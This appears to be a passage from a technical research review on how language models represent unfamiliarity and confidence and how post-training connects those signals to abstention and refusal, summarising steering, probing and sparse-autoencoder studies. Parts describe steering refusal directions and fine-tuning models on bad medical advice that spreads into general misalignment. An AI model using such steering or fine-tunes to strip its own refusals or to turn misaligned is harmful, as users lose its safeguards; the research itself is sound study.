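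After refusal training without the scrambling, the model declined only about 2 per cent of the questions, hardly more than before. Perhaps a model learns this kind of abstention only where it lacks the knowledge. A more mundane explanation is that scrambling makes the model represent the dangerous topics in an unusual way, so later training can easily attach a new response to them.

### What "persistent" was tested against

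In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI argue that some post-training is harder to undo. They report replacing 5 per cent of the data in a reinforcement-learning run with conversations that rewarded 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness (keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports) and making assumptions and uncertainty visible. They gave a comparison model the same amount of training on standard data alone.

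The trait-trained model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit that differed from its training data. On held-out conversations, it scored 0.542 for truthfulness, against 0.371 for the comparison model. Extra refusals explain little of this gap, since the trait-trained model declined 3.2 per cent of those prompts and the comparison model 2.1 per cent. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the broader gains disappeared, so the topics alone were not enough to produce them.

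"Persistent" refers to two further tests. In one, each conversation began with a prompt telling the model to act as a bad medical adviser, whose faults include making overconfident claims. On five health and mental-health tests, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt describing a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had made the model less susceptible to the bad-adviser prompt without making it unresponsive to prompts in general.

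In the other test, they fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and compared the trait-trained model with a version from before the reinforcement learning.

| Fall in score after bad-advice training | Before reinforcement learning | After trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
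| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The change of baseline matters because the trait-trained model had undergone a full run of reinforcement learning that the baseline model had not, and 95 per cent of that run was standard data. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long run might have had the same protective effect. Only the prompting test, which used a matched comparison, links the resistance to the traits, and that test involved no further training.

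Neither test measured whether the model still said "I don't know" when it didn't know. The table gives limited grounds for optimism about abstention. Trait training mostly stopped the bad advice from spreading to other behaviour, but it gave much less protection to medical advice itself, which the fine-tune targeted directly. Teaching a model hundreds of facts about people it has never heard of comes close to training directly against abstention, because every example rewards a confident answer to a question the model had previously been right to decline.

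## How a model registers that it does not know, and whether that decides its answer

Shi and colleagues' probes kept working after a fine-tune, but that doesn't show the model uses the signal they detected when it answers or abstains. To find out, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes too. The repurposing account also requires that the signal already exist in the base model.

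### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A network rarely gives each concept its own neuron, so researchers need another way to isolate a signal. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that breaks a hidden state *x* into parts. It approximates the state as a constant *b* plus a sum of directions *d<sub>j</sub>*, each multiplied by an activation *a<sub>j</sub>*. It has far more directions to choose from than the state has dimensions, but its training loss penalises it for using many at once:

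$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \Bigl\lVert x - b - \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert a(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the last counts the nonzero activations. Ideally, each direction then represents one recognisable property of the text, called a feature.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders trained on the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 models. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the base model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

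They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name. Let *f* be the share of names on which feature *j* is active, for entities of type *t*. The feature's score as a detector of unknown entities is

$$s_j = \min_t \bigl( f^{\,\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\,\text{known}}_{j,t} \bigr)$$

Taking the minimum over the four types rules out features that respond to only one type, such as obscure songs. The same search with the signs reversed gave a known-entity feature. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and the unknown-entity feature on "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers.

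Ferrando and colleagues then tested the assistant version of the same model, whose post-training included examples of declining to answer for lack of knowledge. When they added a large multiple of the unknown-entity direction to its hidden states, the assistant abstained on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced abstention and led the assistant to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. Abstention fell sharply when they edited the weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown-entity direction. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

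These experiments are the main evidence that post-training repurposes an existing mechanism. The autoencoder was built from the base model alone, yet steering with one of its features controls a behaviour that post-training encourages, as the repurposing account predicts.

However, the intervention was large. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and the responses could be erratic. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model answered Berlin without steering. At steering strengths of 200 and 300, it responded that it did not have access to such information, and at 500 it started to describe him as a professional soccer player.

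It's also unclear why steering causes abstention. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity direction makes later parts of the network, including those that retrieve facts about the name, attend less to it. A steered model might therefore abstain because it has registered the name as unfamiliar, or because steering has stopped it from recalling the answer.

### A default that familiarity switches off

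Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, seems to have a more elaborate version of this mechanism. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it has no definitive record of him. If it receives the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continues with "pickleball". The guess is reasonable as text prediction, since such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport.

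Tracing how the model's features influence one another suggests that the chat version declines by default, because features that respond to almost any chat-formatted prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features. A generic feature for first names seems to activate features for unfamiliar names, which also promote declining. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him appear to activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "basketball".

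Interventions mostly support this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt makes the model name an apparently random sport, and weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produces words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features isn't enough to stop the model from naming Jordan's sport. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activity, so the connections identified so far can explain only part of the behaviour.

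The mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model names a famous one that he didn't write. His name weakly activates the "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Weakening the "known" features enough makes the model decline. It declines without this intervention when asked about a less well-known researcher. On this account, such misfires cause some hallucinations.

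This kind of default may also explain why fine-tuning on facts about invented people could eliminate abstention so completely. If each new example strengthens the connection that switches the default off, the model may soon switch it off for any name. This is a conjecture, because nobody has traced the circuit before and after such a fine-tune. If it is right, fine-tuning would only need to change the link between signal and behaviour, and the model could still register which names were unfamiliar.

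### The same feature at ordinary strength

Large interventions can activate parts of a network that normal inputs never would. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore took the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found and tested them at the values they take on ordinary questions. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstention rose from 33 to 79 per cent. The original scoring method, which searched for stock phrases, would have given 92 per cent instead of 79, so some of the near-universal abstention in the first study was due to its scoring method.

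Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to one of two fixed values at the last token of the name, using 400 new questions. The first value was near the 95th percentile of the feature's normal range. The second was the value that the published steering produces, which is far above any in the unedited data.

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
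| 15.5, high but natural | 38.5% |
| 117.8, as in steering | 49.0% |

The natural value raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.2 to 4.2), and the extreme value raised it by 12 points when applied to the same token. The published steering's 46-point rise can't be fairly compared with the 1.5-point rise, because that steering also edited the tokens after the name.

Despite that contrast, the feature may work the same way outside its normal range as within it. Moving it from its median to the natural target changes it by about 11 units, while moving it to the extreme target changes it by about 112. The effect is between 0.1 and 0.15 points per unit in both cases. The results are therefore consistent with a feature that always has a weak influence, with steering producing a larger effect when it moves the feature further. But a weak influence can't explain why the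 model abstains so much more on unknown entities than on known ones.

The known-entity feature did no better in a test of recall. Che and Li asked the same questions using either an entity's common name or a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The information that improved recall was therefore present at that token but not in this feature.

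### Installation, removal and rescue

To measure how much of a behaviour a signal explains, Che and Li exchanged its values between matched questions. Let *c*<sub>0</sub> be a question about a known entity and *c*<sub>1</sub> one about an unknown entity, with natural signal values *Z*<sub>0</sub> and *Z*<sub>1</sub>. *Y*(*c*, *Z*) is the abstention rate on question *c* with the signal set to *Z*, and Δ is the natural difference, *Y*(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *Z*<sub>1</sub>) − *Y*(*c*<sub>0</sub>, *Z*<sub>0</sub>). Then

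$$\text{installation} = \frac{Y(c_0,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_1,Z_0)}{\Delta}$$

Installation gives a known entity the signal of an unknown one, to measure how far that signal is enough to produce abstention. Removal gives an unknown entity the signal of a known one, to measure how far abstention depends on the signal. A score of 1 means swapping the signal accounts for the whole difference in abstention between known and unknown entities.

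Rescue is a further test of dependence. The experimenters disturb an earlier layer in a way that lowers abstention, then restore the signal to its natural value in a later layer. If *Y<sub>U</sub>* is the abstention rate after the disturbance and *Y<sub>UR</sub>* the rate after the restoration, then

$$\text{rescue} = \frac{Y_{UR}-Y_U}{Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y_U}$$

This is the share of the lost abstention that returns. A high score means that the disturbance mostly acted through the signal.

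Che and Li applied the tests to the published features and to broader known–unknown directions. They computed the broader directions by subtracting the average hidden state for known entities from the average for unknown ones. To check that the tests could detect a strong effect, they also ran them on 147 features that a small model, Pythia-70M, uses to choose between singular and plural verbs.

| Signal | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
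|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Verb-agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The published features explain little of the difference, though with only 148 pairs of questions, the estimates are imprecise. The interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature might account for a third of the difference or none of it. The verb-agreement result shows that the method can succeed, but it isn't directly comparable because it involved 147 features at six places in the network instead of one feature at one place.

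The Llama direction was almost sufficient for abstention. Without intervention, the assistant abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones. Installing the unknown-entity values in the known-entity questions raised abstentions from 120 to 280, but removing those values from the unknown-entity questions lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287. In the rescue test, a disturbance at layer 12 lowered abstentions on unknown-entity questions from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction at layer 15 raised them to 262.

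In Gemma, removing the direction eliminated 61 per cent of the difference, but installing it reproduced only 27 per cent. Abstention depended on the direction, but the direction alone was not enough to cause it. The disturbance eliminated 22 abstentions and restoring the direction recovered only 2, though this estimate of rescue is based on very few responses.

Llama's answers could still depend on familiarity despite the low removal score. A network may carry the same information at several tokens or layers, in which case erasing one copy would make little difference. Che and Li saw something similar with a direction for refusing instructions. Removing it at one token and one layer lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it throughout the network lowered them by 45.

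For the same reason, the audit doesn't overturn the finding by Ferrando and colleagues that editing the weights to block the unknown-entity direction everywhere greatly reduced abstention. This is still the best evidence that the assistant depends on something the base model already had. But changing so many weights could also have damaged other things, and Ferrando and colleagues describe random-feature controls only for steering.

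The audit makes steering results weaker evidence that post-training repurposed a signal from the base model. The published features came from the base model, but at ordinary strength they account for little of the difference in abstention. The broader directions account for more of it, but Che and Li fitted them in the assistants, so their success doesn't show that the assistants inherited the signal. A stricter test would fit the known–unknown direction in a base model, then add it to the assistant and remove it.

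### Detection without control

If many directions can reveal that an entity is unfamiliar, most of them may not affect the response. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found this in the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B. They paired questions about invented places and people, such as the capital of "Norlandia", with questions about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer onwards, but the model still made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented places and people.

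Some of that perfect detection may be trivial. The length of the vector that represents the name before any processing was enough to classify 83 per cent of the entities correctly. That length probably reflects how rare the name's tokens are. But a single part of the network also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, which is harder to explain by strange spelling alone.

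When Galeone and colleagues took the direction that best separated the groups and added it to the model's hidden states, the model invented more answers, not fewer. Adding another direction, based on words that typically open a cautious or a confident reply, reduced invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent and caused no false refusals on 50 real questions. Rotating this direction by 15 degrees towards one based on words of refusal worked better. The model then declined 73 and 60 per cent of two further sets of invented questions, and wrongly declined 1.8 per cent of real ones.

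Galeone and colleagues also measured the cosine between the detection and refusal directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.12 in this model and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. They rightly warn that the cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work, since the cosine between two directions that both detected invented entities almost perfectly was only 0.11.

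Their conclusion about training is less well supported. The cosine between the two directions was 0.1197 in the base model and 0.1200 in the assistant, and they infer that pre-training created the separation between detection and control. But they calculated both directions from the output layer's weights for a handful of tokens, so the match shows only that post-training barely changed those weights. It doesn't show how earlier layers use the signal, which is where post-training would have had to connect unfamiliarity with abstention.

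An informal experiment from 2026 tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,369 questions. About 1,030 had no definite answer, for reasons such as being subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A probe at layer 15 distinguished these from the answerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 97.4 per cent, but the model abstained on only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

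The model abstained slightly more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, declining 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions, or 27 per cent. This may be because many of the answerable questions came from trivia sets. A model of this size won't know all the answers and may be right to decline. By contrast, it can reasonably discuss a subjective question without claiming to settle it, and a judge might count that as an answer.

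The judge was a small model, with 3 billion parameters, and was checked against human judgement on only 15 responses. Kirichenko and colleagues measured a much higher recall, 0.66, for an 8B Llama 3.1 assistant, but the mix of questions and the definition of abstention may explain much of the difference.

The probe may also have learned to recognise topics or styles, because the two groups of questions came from different sources. The unanswerable questions that the model answered lay further towards the "unanswerable" end of the layer-15 direction than those it declined (−1.82 against −1.47 on average). This is unsurprising if the direction measures how philosophical or speculative a question sounds. The experiment also only measured correlations, without altering the signal, so it can't show whether the model fails to use information that a question is unanswerable or never represents that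 information in a form that could guide a response.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

The evidence that models use an internal signal is better when the signal is confidence in a particular answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 four-option factual questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was also tested but left out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions. The conclusions therefore apply to assistants that already abstain fairly often.

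In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer. Kumaran and colleagues calculated a confidence score by taking the probability of the chosen option and adjusting it with a temperature fitted on other questions. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, though every question did. Because the confidence scores came from the first phase, the option to abstain could not have influenced them.

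| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Abstention when allowed | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 31.2% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 73.1% |

(The paper also gives Gemma's abstention rate as 27.2 per cent, but 31.2 is the figure that fits its accuracy.)

First-phase confidence predicted abstention in all four models. In GPT-4o, raising confidence by 10 percentage points lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. The standardised effect of confidence was roughly ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily one could find relevant text on Wikipedia. GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to have simply declined questions that looked hard.

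Still, confidence explained less than half of the variation in abstention, and abstention wasn't very selective. Assuming GPT-4o kept the same preferred answers in the second phase, it declined about 63 per cent of the questions it had previously got wrong and 53 per cent of those it had got right, a *d* of about 0.3 on the measure of separation used earlier for abstention training. A model can base its abstentions on confidence and still choose poorly which questions to decline, if its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right or if other factors strongly affect the decision.

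### Changing confidence inside the network

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma. They took 25 questions with a large gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, and 25 with a small gap. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the contrast didn't come from a difference in accuracy. They subtracted the average hidden state of the small-gap group from that of the large-gap group to get a steering vector, then added or subtracted this vector while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

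Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. Each steering vector was at most 6 per cent as long as the hidden state, compared with about 200 per cent in the experiments on unfamiliar names. Such a large effect from such a small change is good evidence that this direction matters to the decision to abstain, although the experiment did not test whether the edited values stayed within their natural range.

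It's less clear that the direction represents confidence. The 50 questions were selected using the model's inclination to abstain, so the vector could simply be a direction for choosing the fifth option. A vector from the first phase, when there was no such option, would have been a better test. Steering also did little to make the remaining answers more reliable. Accuracy was 59.2 per cent when Gemma answered a third of the questions and 53.7 per cent when it answered 93 per cent of them.

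Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to try to separate a change in confidence from a change in the rule for acting on it. They attribute 67.1 per cent of the effect of steering to a shift of confidence between the answers and the option to abstain, and 26.2 per cent to a change in the rule. But Gemma always chose the most probable of the five options, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than its best answer. The analysis treats the change in the difference between these two probabilities as the intermediate cause. Because that difference determines whether Gemma abstains, its change was bound to explain much of the outcome, and the 67.1 per cent adds little evidence about which internal signal was responsible.

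### Confidence against a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models, and first-phase confidence still predicted it. For GPT-4o, the threshold and confidence had nearly equal standardised effects (1.03 and 1.09). The four models responded to the threshold much better than the smaller open models in Moon's study, where abstention hardly changed with it.

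GPT-4o didn't follow the rule exactly. When its confidence is 80 per cent, it should answer at any threshold below 80 per cent, but the fitted equation predicts that it will abstain half the time at a threshold of 46 per cent. DeepSeek followed the rule more closely, with a corresponding threshold of about 76 per cent.

With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on under 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues therefore generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100 per cent. Abstention also rose with the threshold when averaged over all 20 paraphrases, so the effect isn't specific to one prompt. But how much the model used its confidence evidently depended on the wording, as it did in Moon's experiments.

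### A confident model can be consistently wrong about itself

Abstention also depended on more than the probabilities of the answers. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its first-phase answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but adding it to token probability improved the prediction of abstention in all four models.

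Probes of the hidden state just before Gemma's answer predicted 58 per cent of the variation in its token-based confidence and 39 per cent of the variation in its stated confidence, which supports the idea that the two have a common source. The probes still predicted each measure well after controlling for the other, so the state seems to hold more information about confidence than either measure captures.

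The same hidden state poorly predicted whether Gemma was right. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token-based confidence. This helps reconcile the causal results with the gap between detection and behaviour. Gemma's confidence may well influence whether it abstains, but strengthening that influence wouldn't make it abstain on the right questions unless its confidence became more accurate.

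All four models in these experiments were assistants, so the results don't show whether the models learned to act on confidence in pre-training or in post-training. The first two phases need only the probabilities of numbered options, which a base model can provide when its prompt contains worked examples. Running these phases on both the base and assistant versions of the open models, with the same examples in every prompt, would show how much of the link between confidence and abstention existed before post-training.

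## What base and post-trained models share internally

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, measured factual knowledge, truthfulness, confidence and safety refusal inside both base models and the assistants made from them, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each family they studied the base model, a version after SFT alone and the developer's final "Instruct" version. The SFT version of Llama comes from the separate Tülu 3 project and isn't an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model, so differences between the two may reflect different training data as much as additional training.

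### Where the models keep facts

To find where a model stores a fact, Du and colleagues used causal tracing. They gave the model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and had it answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then replaced one of its hidden states with the state that a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", had produced at the same layer *l* and token *i*, and recorded

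$$M_i^l = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

A high value means the information at that place pushes the model towards "TRUE". Averaging over many pairs gives a map of the places that matter. On seven sets of statements, the Llama base model's maps correlated with the Instruct model's at 0.981 to 0.998, and the base model's maps correlated with the SFT model's at 0.979 to 0.998.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks. The two statements differ only in the subject, so replacing the subject's state in an early layer is nearly the same as replacing the word. That should change the answer in any model that can do the task. Du and colleagues also set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so the unimportant places agree exactly.

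Du and colleagues exchanged internal states between base and post-trained models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and develops new ones alongside them.

For other behaviour, the later layers of an assistant may depend much more on changes in the earlier ones. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by joining the early layers of one version to the late layers of another. Let *U* be the state that the early layers produce and *L* the late layers, with *B* for the base model and *D* for the post-trained one. At the first token on which the two models disagree, *Y*(*U*, *L*) is the lead, in logits, of the post-trained model's choice over the base model's. The dependence of the late layers on the early ones is

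$$C = \bigl[Y(U_D,L_D)-Y(U_D,L_B)\bigr] - \bigl[Y(U_B,L_D)-Y(U_B,L_B)\bigr]$$

If *C* is zero, the new late layers work as well on the base model's early state as on their own. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the new late layers raised the lead by 2.44 logits on their own early state but by only 0.76 on the base model's. On maths prompts, a Llama model fine-tuned for maths showed no such dependence, with gains of 3.28 and 3.43. The simplest picture of suppression, a removable mask over the last few layers, therefore fits some kinds of post-training much better than others.

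Zhou also showed that *C* depends on the cue. Two groups of models were fine-tuned to give identical responses, one after ordinary instructions and the other after made-up codes. The codes raised *C* by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou didn't test abstention, so applying this result to it by analogy is only a guess. Training a model to say "I don't know" might require little change to the early layers if the response is tied to a signal of unfamiliarity that the base model already has, and more if it is tied to a new cue.

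### A direction for truth

To compare how the models represent truthfulness, Du and colleagues used the difference of means, the most common way of finding a direction for some property. They took the average hidden state at the last token of true statements and subtracted the average for false ones:

$$t^l = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{true}}} h_i^l(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{false}}} h_i^l(s)$$

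The same vector can be used for steering or as a probe, which measures how far a new hidden state points along it. The table shows how well the Llama Instruct model's own vector and the base model's vector worked in the Instruct model. Du and colleagues calculated each vector from the other five sets of statements. The steering effect is the change in the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible change.

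| Statements about | Probe accuracy, own vector | Probe accuracy, base vector | Steering effect, own vector | Steering effect, base vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animal | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

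The two probes are within four percentage points of each other, except in Mistral, where they are within five. The steering results matter more, because steering along a direction found in the base model still changes the assistant's answers. This suggests that post-training does not completely change how the network represents truth.

This result may not extend to uncertainty, because the statements were simple and unambiguous and the model only had to judge claims it was given. An assistant could keep the base model's distinction between true and false but lose its distinction between what it can and can't recall. A useful extension would add statements about obscure or invented things and test whether they fall between the true and false ones in both the base and post-trained models.

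As with unfamiliar names, a model's answers may not reflect what the network represents. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes distinguished true statements from false ones with scores at or near the maximum in every model, yet several base models answered incorrectly. Post-training corrected those answers, although it had worsened judgements about who wrote a text.

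Laubrock then showed that a little training can change which information a model's answers draw on. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news articles correctly labelled as human or AI writing. This improved its judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgements of chat messages, with little change in what probes could read from the texts. The model had learned to rely on features that mark AI writing in news but partly mark human writing in chats. R-Tuning may carry over poorly to new questions for the same reason.

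### Neurons that regulate confidence

If post-training mostly sharpens a model's probabilities, one candidate for the mechanism is a small group of neurons near the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the final layer, which flatten the output distribution while hardly affecting which token is most likely. They write into directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. But the network rescales its final state to a standard length before calculating the logits, so a larger component in those directions shrinks the components that determine the logits.

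In the simplest case, suppose the part of the state that the output layer reads has length *r*, and the entropy neurons add an ignored part of length *a* at right angles to it. Every logit then shrinks by the same factor, just as if someone had applied a temperature of

$$\tau = \frac{\sqrt{r^2+a^2}}{r} = \sqrt{1+\frac{a^2}{r^2}}$$

Weakening these neurons would make a model more confident without changing how it ranks its options. Post-training has roughly the same effect, and temperature scaling reverses it.

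Du and colleagues looked for the neurons in base and post-trained models. They took the quarter of final-layer neurons with the largest output weights and, from those, the ten whose weights *w* had the most even effect on the logits, measured by

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{W_U\,w}{\lVert W_U\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where *W<sub>U</sub>* is the output layer's weight matrix and its norm is taken row by row. In five pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama and Mistral families, 8 to 10 of the ten neurons were the same. Their weights had barely changed either, so Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

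That conclusion is too strong. The comparison covers the weights through which these neurons affect the output, but not how strongly they fire. Their activity depends on earlier layers, which post-training does change, so the same ten neurons could be less active in the assistant. Measuring their activations on the same questions in both versions, then swapping those activations between versions, would show whether the conclusion holds.

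This handful of neurons may not be able to account for the whole effect. Kadavath and colleagues corrected the model's overconfidence with a temperature of 2.5. If nothing else changed, producing that much overconfidence would require the ignored part of the base model's state to be at least 2.3 times as long as the rest. That seems a lot for so few neurons, but it is an empirical question.

Laubrock also told models that either 20 or 80 per cent of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20 to 80 per cent should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or about 2.77. Base models shifted by less than this and most post-trained models by more. A model that multiplies all its log-odds would overreact in this way, but so might one that had learned to give more weight to its instructions. The mechanism behind the sharpening remains unknown, although a linear map to the base model's final states can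 partly reverse it.

### Refusal before and after post-training

Du and colleagues found the largest internal change in safety refusal. They again used the difference of means, this time between harmful and harmless prompts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had shown that adding such a vector makes chat models refuse harmless requests. Du and colleagues tried vectors from different versions of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many of 100 harmless prompts each model refused.

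| Vector added | Base model | Tülu SFT | Meta Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| From Tülu SFT | – | 100% | 98% |
| From Meta Instruct | – | – | 100% |

The base model's vector pointed in a very different direction from the other two and had almost no effect on the Instruct model. In Gemma-2-9B, the base vector caused refusals on 9 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 75 per cent for the assistant's own vector. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, the figures were 27 and 68 per cent.

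Du and colleagues treat the 85 per cent in the SFT model as an anomaly and suggest that preference optimisation later reduced Llama's tendency to refuse. The data can't show this, because the SFT and Instruct models come from different developers. The 98 per cent is at least as interesting, because it means that two post-training programmes starting from the same base model produced vectors that worked almost interchangeably in the Instruct model. Both programmes may have built on something in the base model that the base vector failed to isolate, or they may simply have trained the model to open its refusals in the same way.

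The base vector had several disadvantages. The base model refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests, so its vector mostly captures the difference between harmful and harmless content rather than refusal. Du and colleagues also took the three Llama vectors from different token positions, choosing the most effective one for each model, and the prompt formats differed too. They added each vector at its original length, so a shorter base vector would have had a weaker effect. The base vector did fail to transfer, but that doesn't prove that post-training created an entirely new refusal mechanism.

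### Base models that already refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Base LLMs refuse too* that base models refuse some harmful requests. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, in a format that marked the user's and the assistant's turns. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent and their chat versions 90 per cent, while both refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests. Adding a refusal vector from either version made the base models refuse more than 88 per cent of harmful requests. For Qwen and Gemma, Kissane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

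Du and colleagues studied the same Qwen and Gemma models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, but the results are compatible. Kissane and colleagues moved vectors from the chat model to the base model, while Du and colleagues moved them from base to chat. Both results would follow if the chat model's vector contains an old component, which the base model responds to, and a new one that post-training added. The chat vector would work in both models, but the base vector would lack the part that the chat model now relies on most. The asymmetry was reversed for facts, where base states worked in the chat model but the chat model's states often failed in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to have changed what triggers refusal while leaving the old triggers for facts working.

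Readers of the post by Kissane and colleagues objected that these might not be pure base models. Qwen and Gemma 2 were released after ChatGPT, so their pre-training text may include conversations in which an AI assistant refuses a request. The technical report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pre-training data that included instruction-following examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google also filtered Gemma 2's pre-training data for unsafe content. On this view, the base models refuse because part of their post-training happened during pre-training.

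Older models weaken the objection without removing it. LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT, and the base model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, whose training data are public, refused 13 per cent of them in a bare format and all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. So pre-training on text written before ChatGPT can produce refusals. But LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations, and refusal vectors transferred less well between the two.

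In some of their refusals, the older models claimed that they didn't understand the request or weren't able to help. Kissane and colleagues call these "incompetent refusals". People often write such things online, so a base model has plenty of examples to learn from. These studies also define refusal loosely. Du and colleagues counted any response that began with a phrase from a list, which includes "I don't" and "I'm unable to" as well as "I will not". Some of what they measured as safety refusal may therefore be what this report calls abstention.

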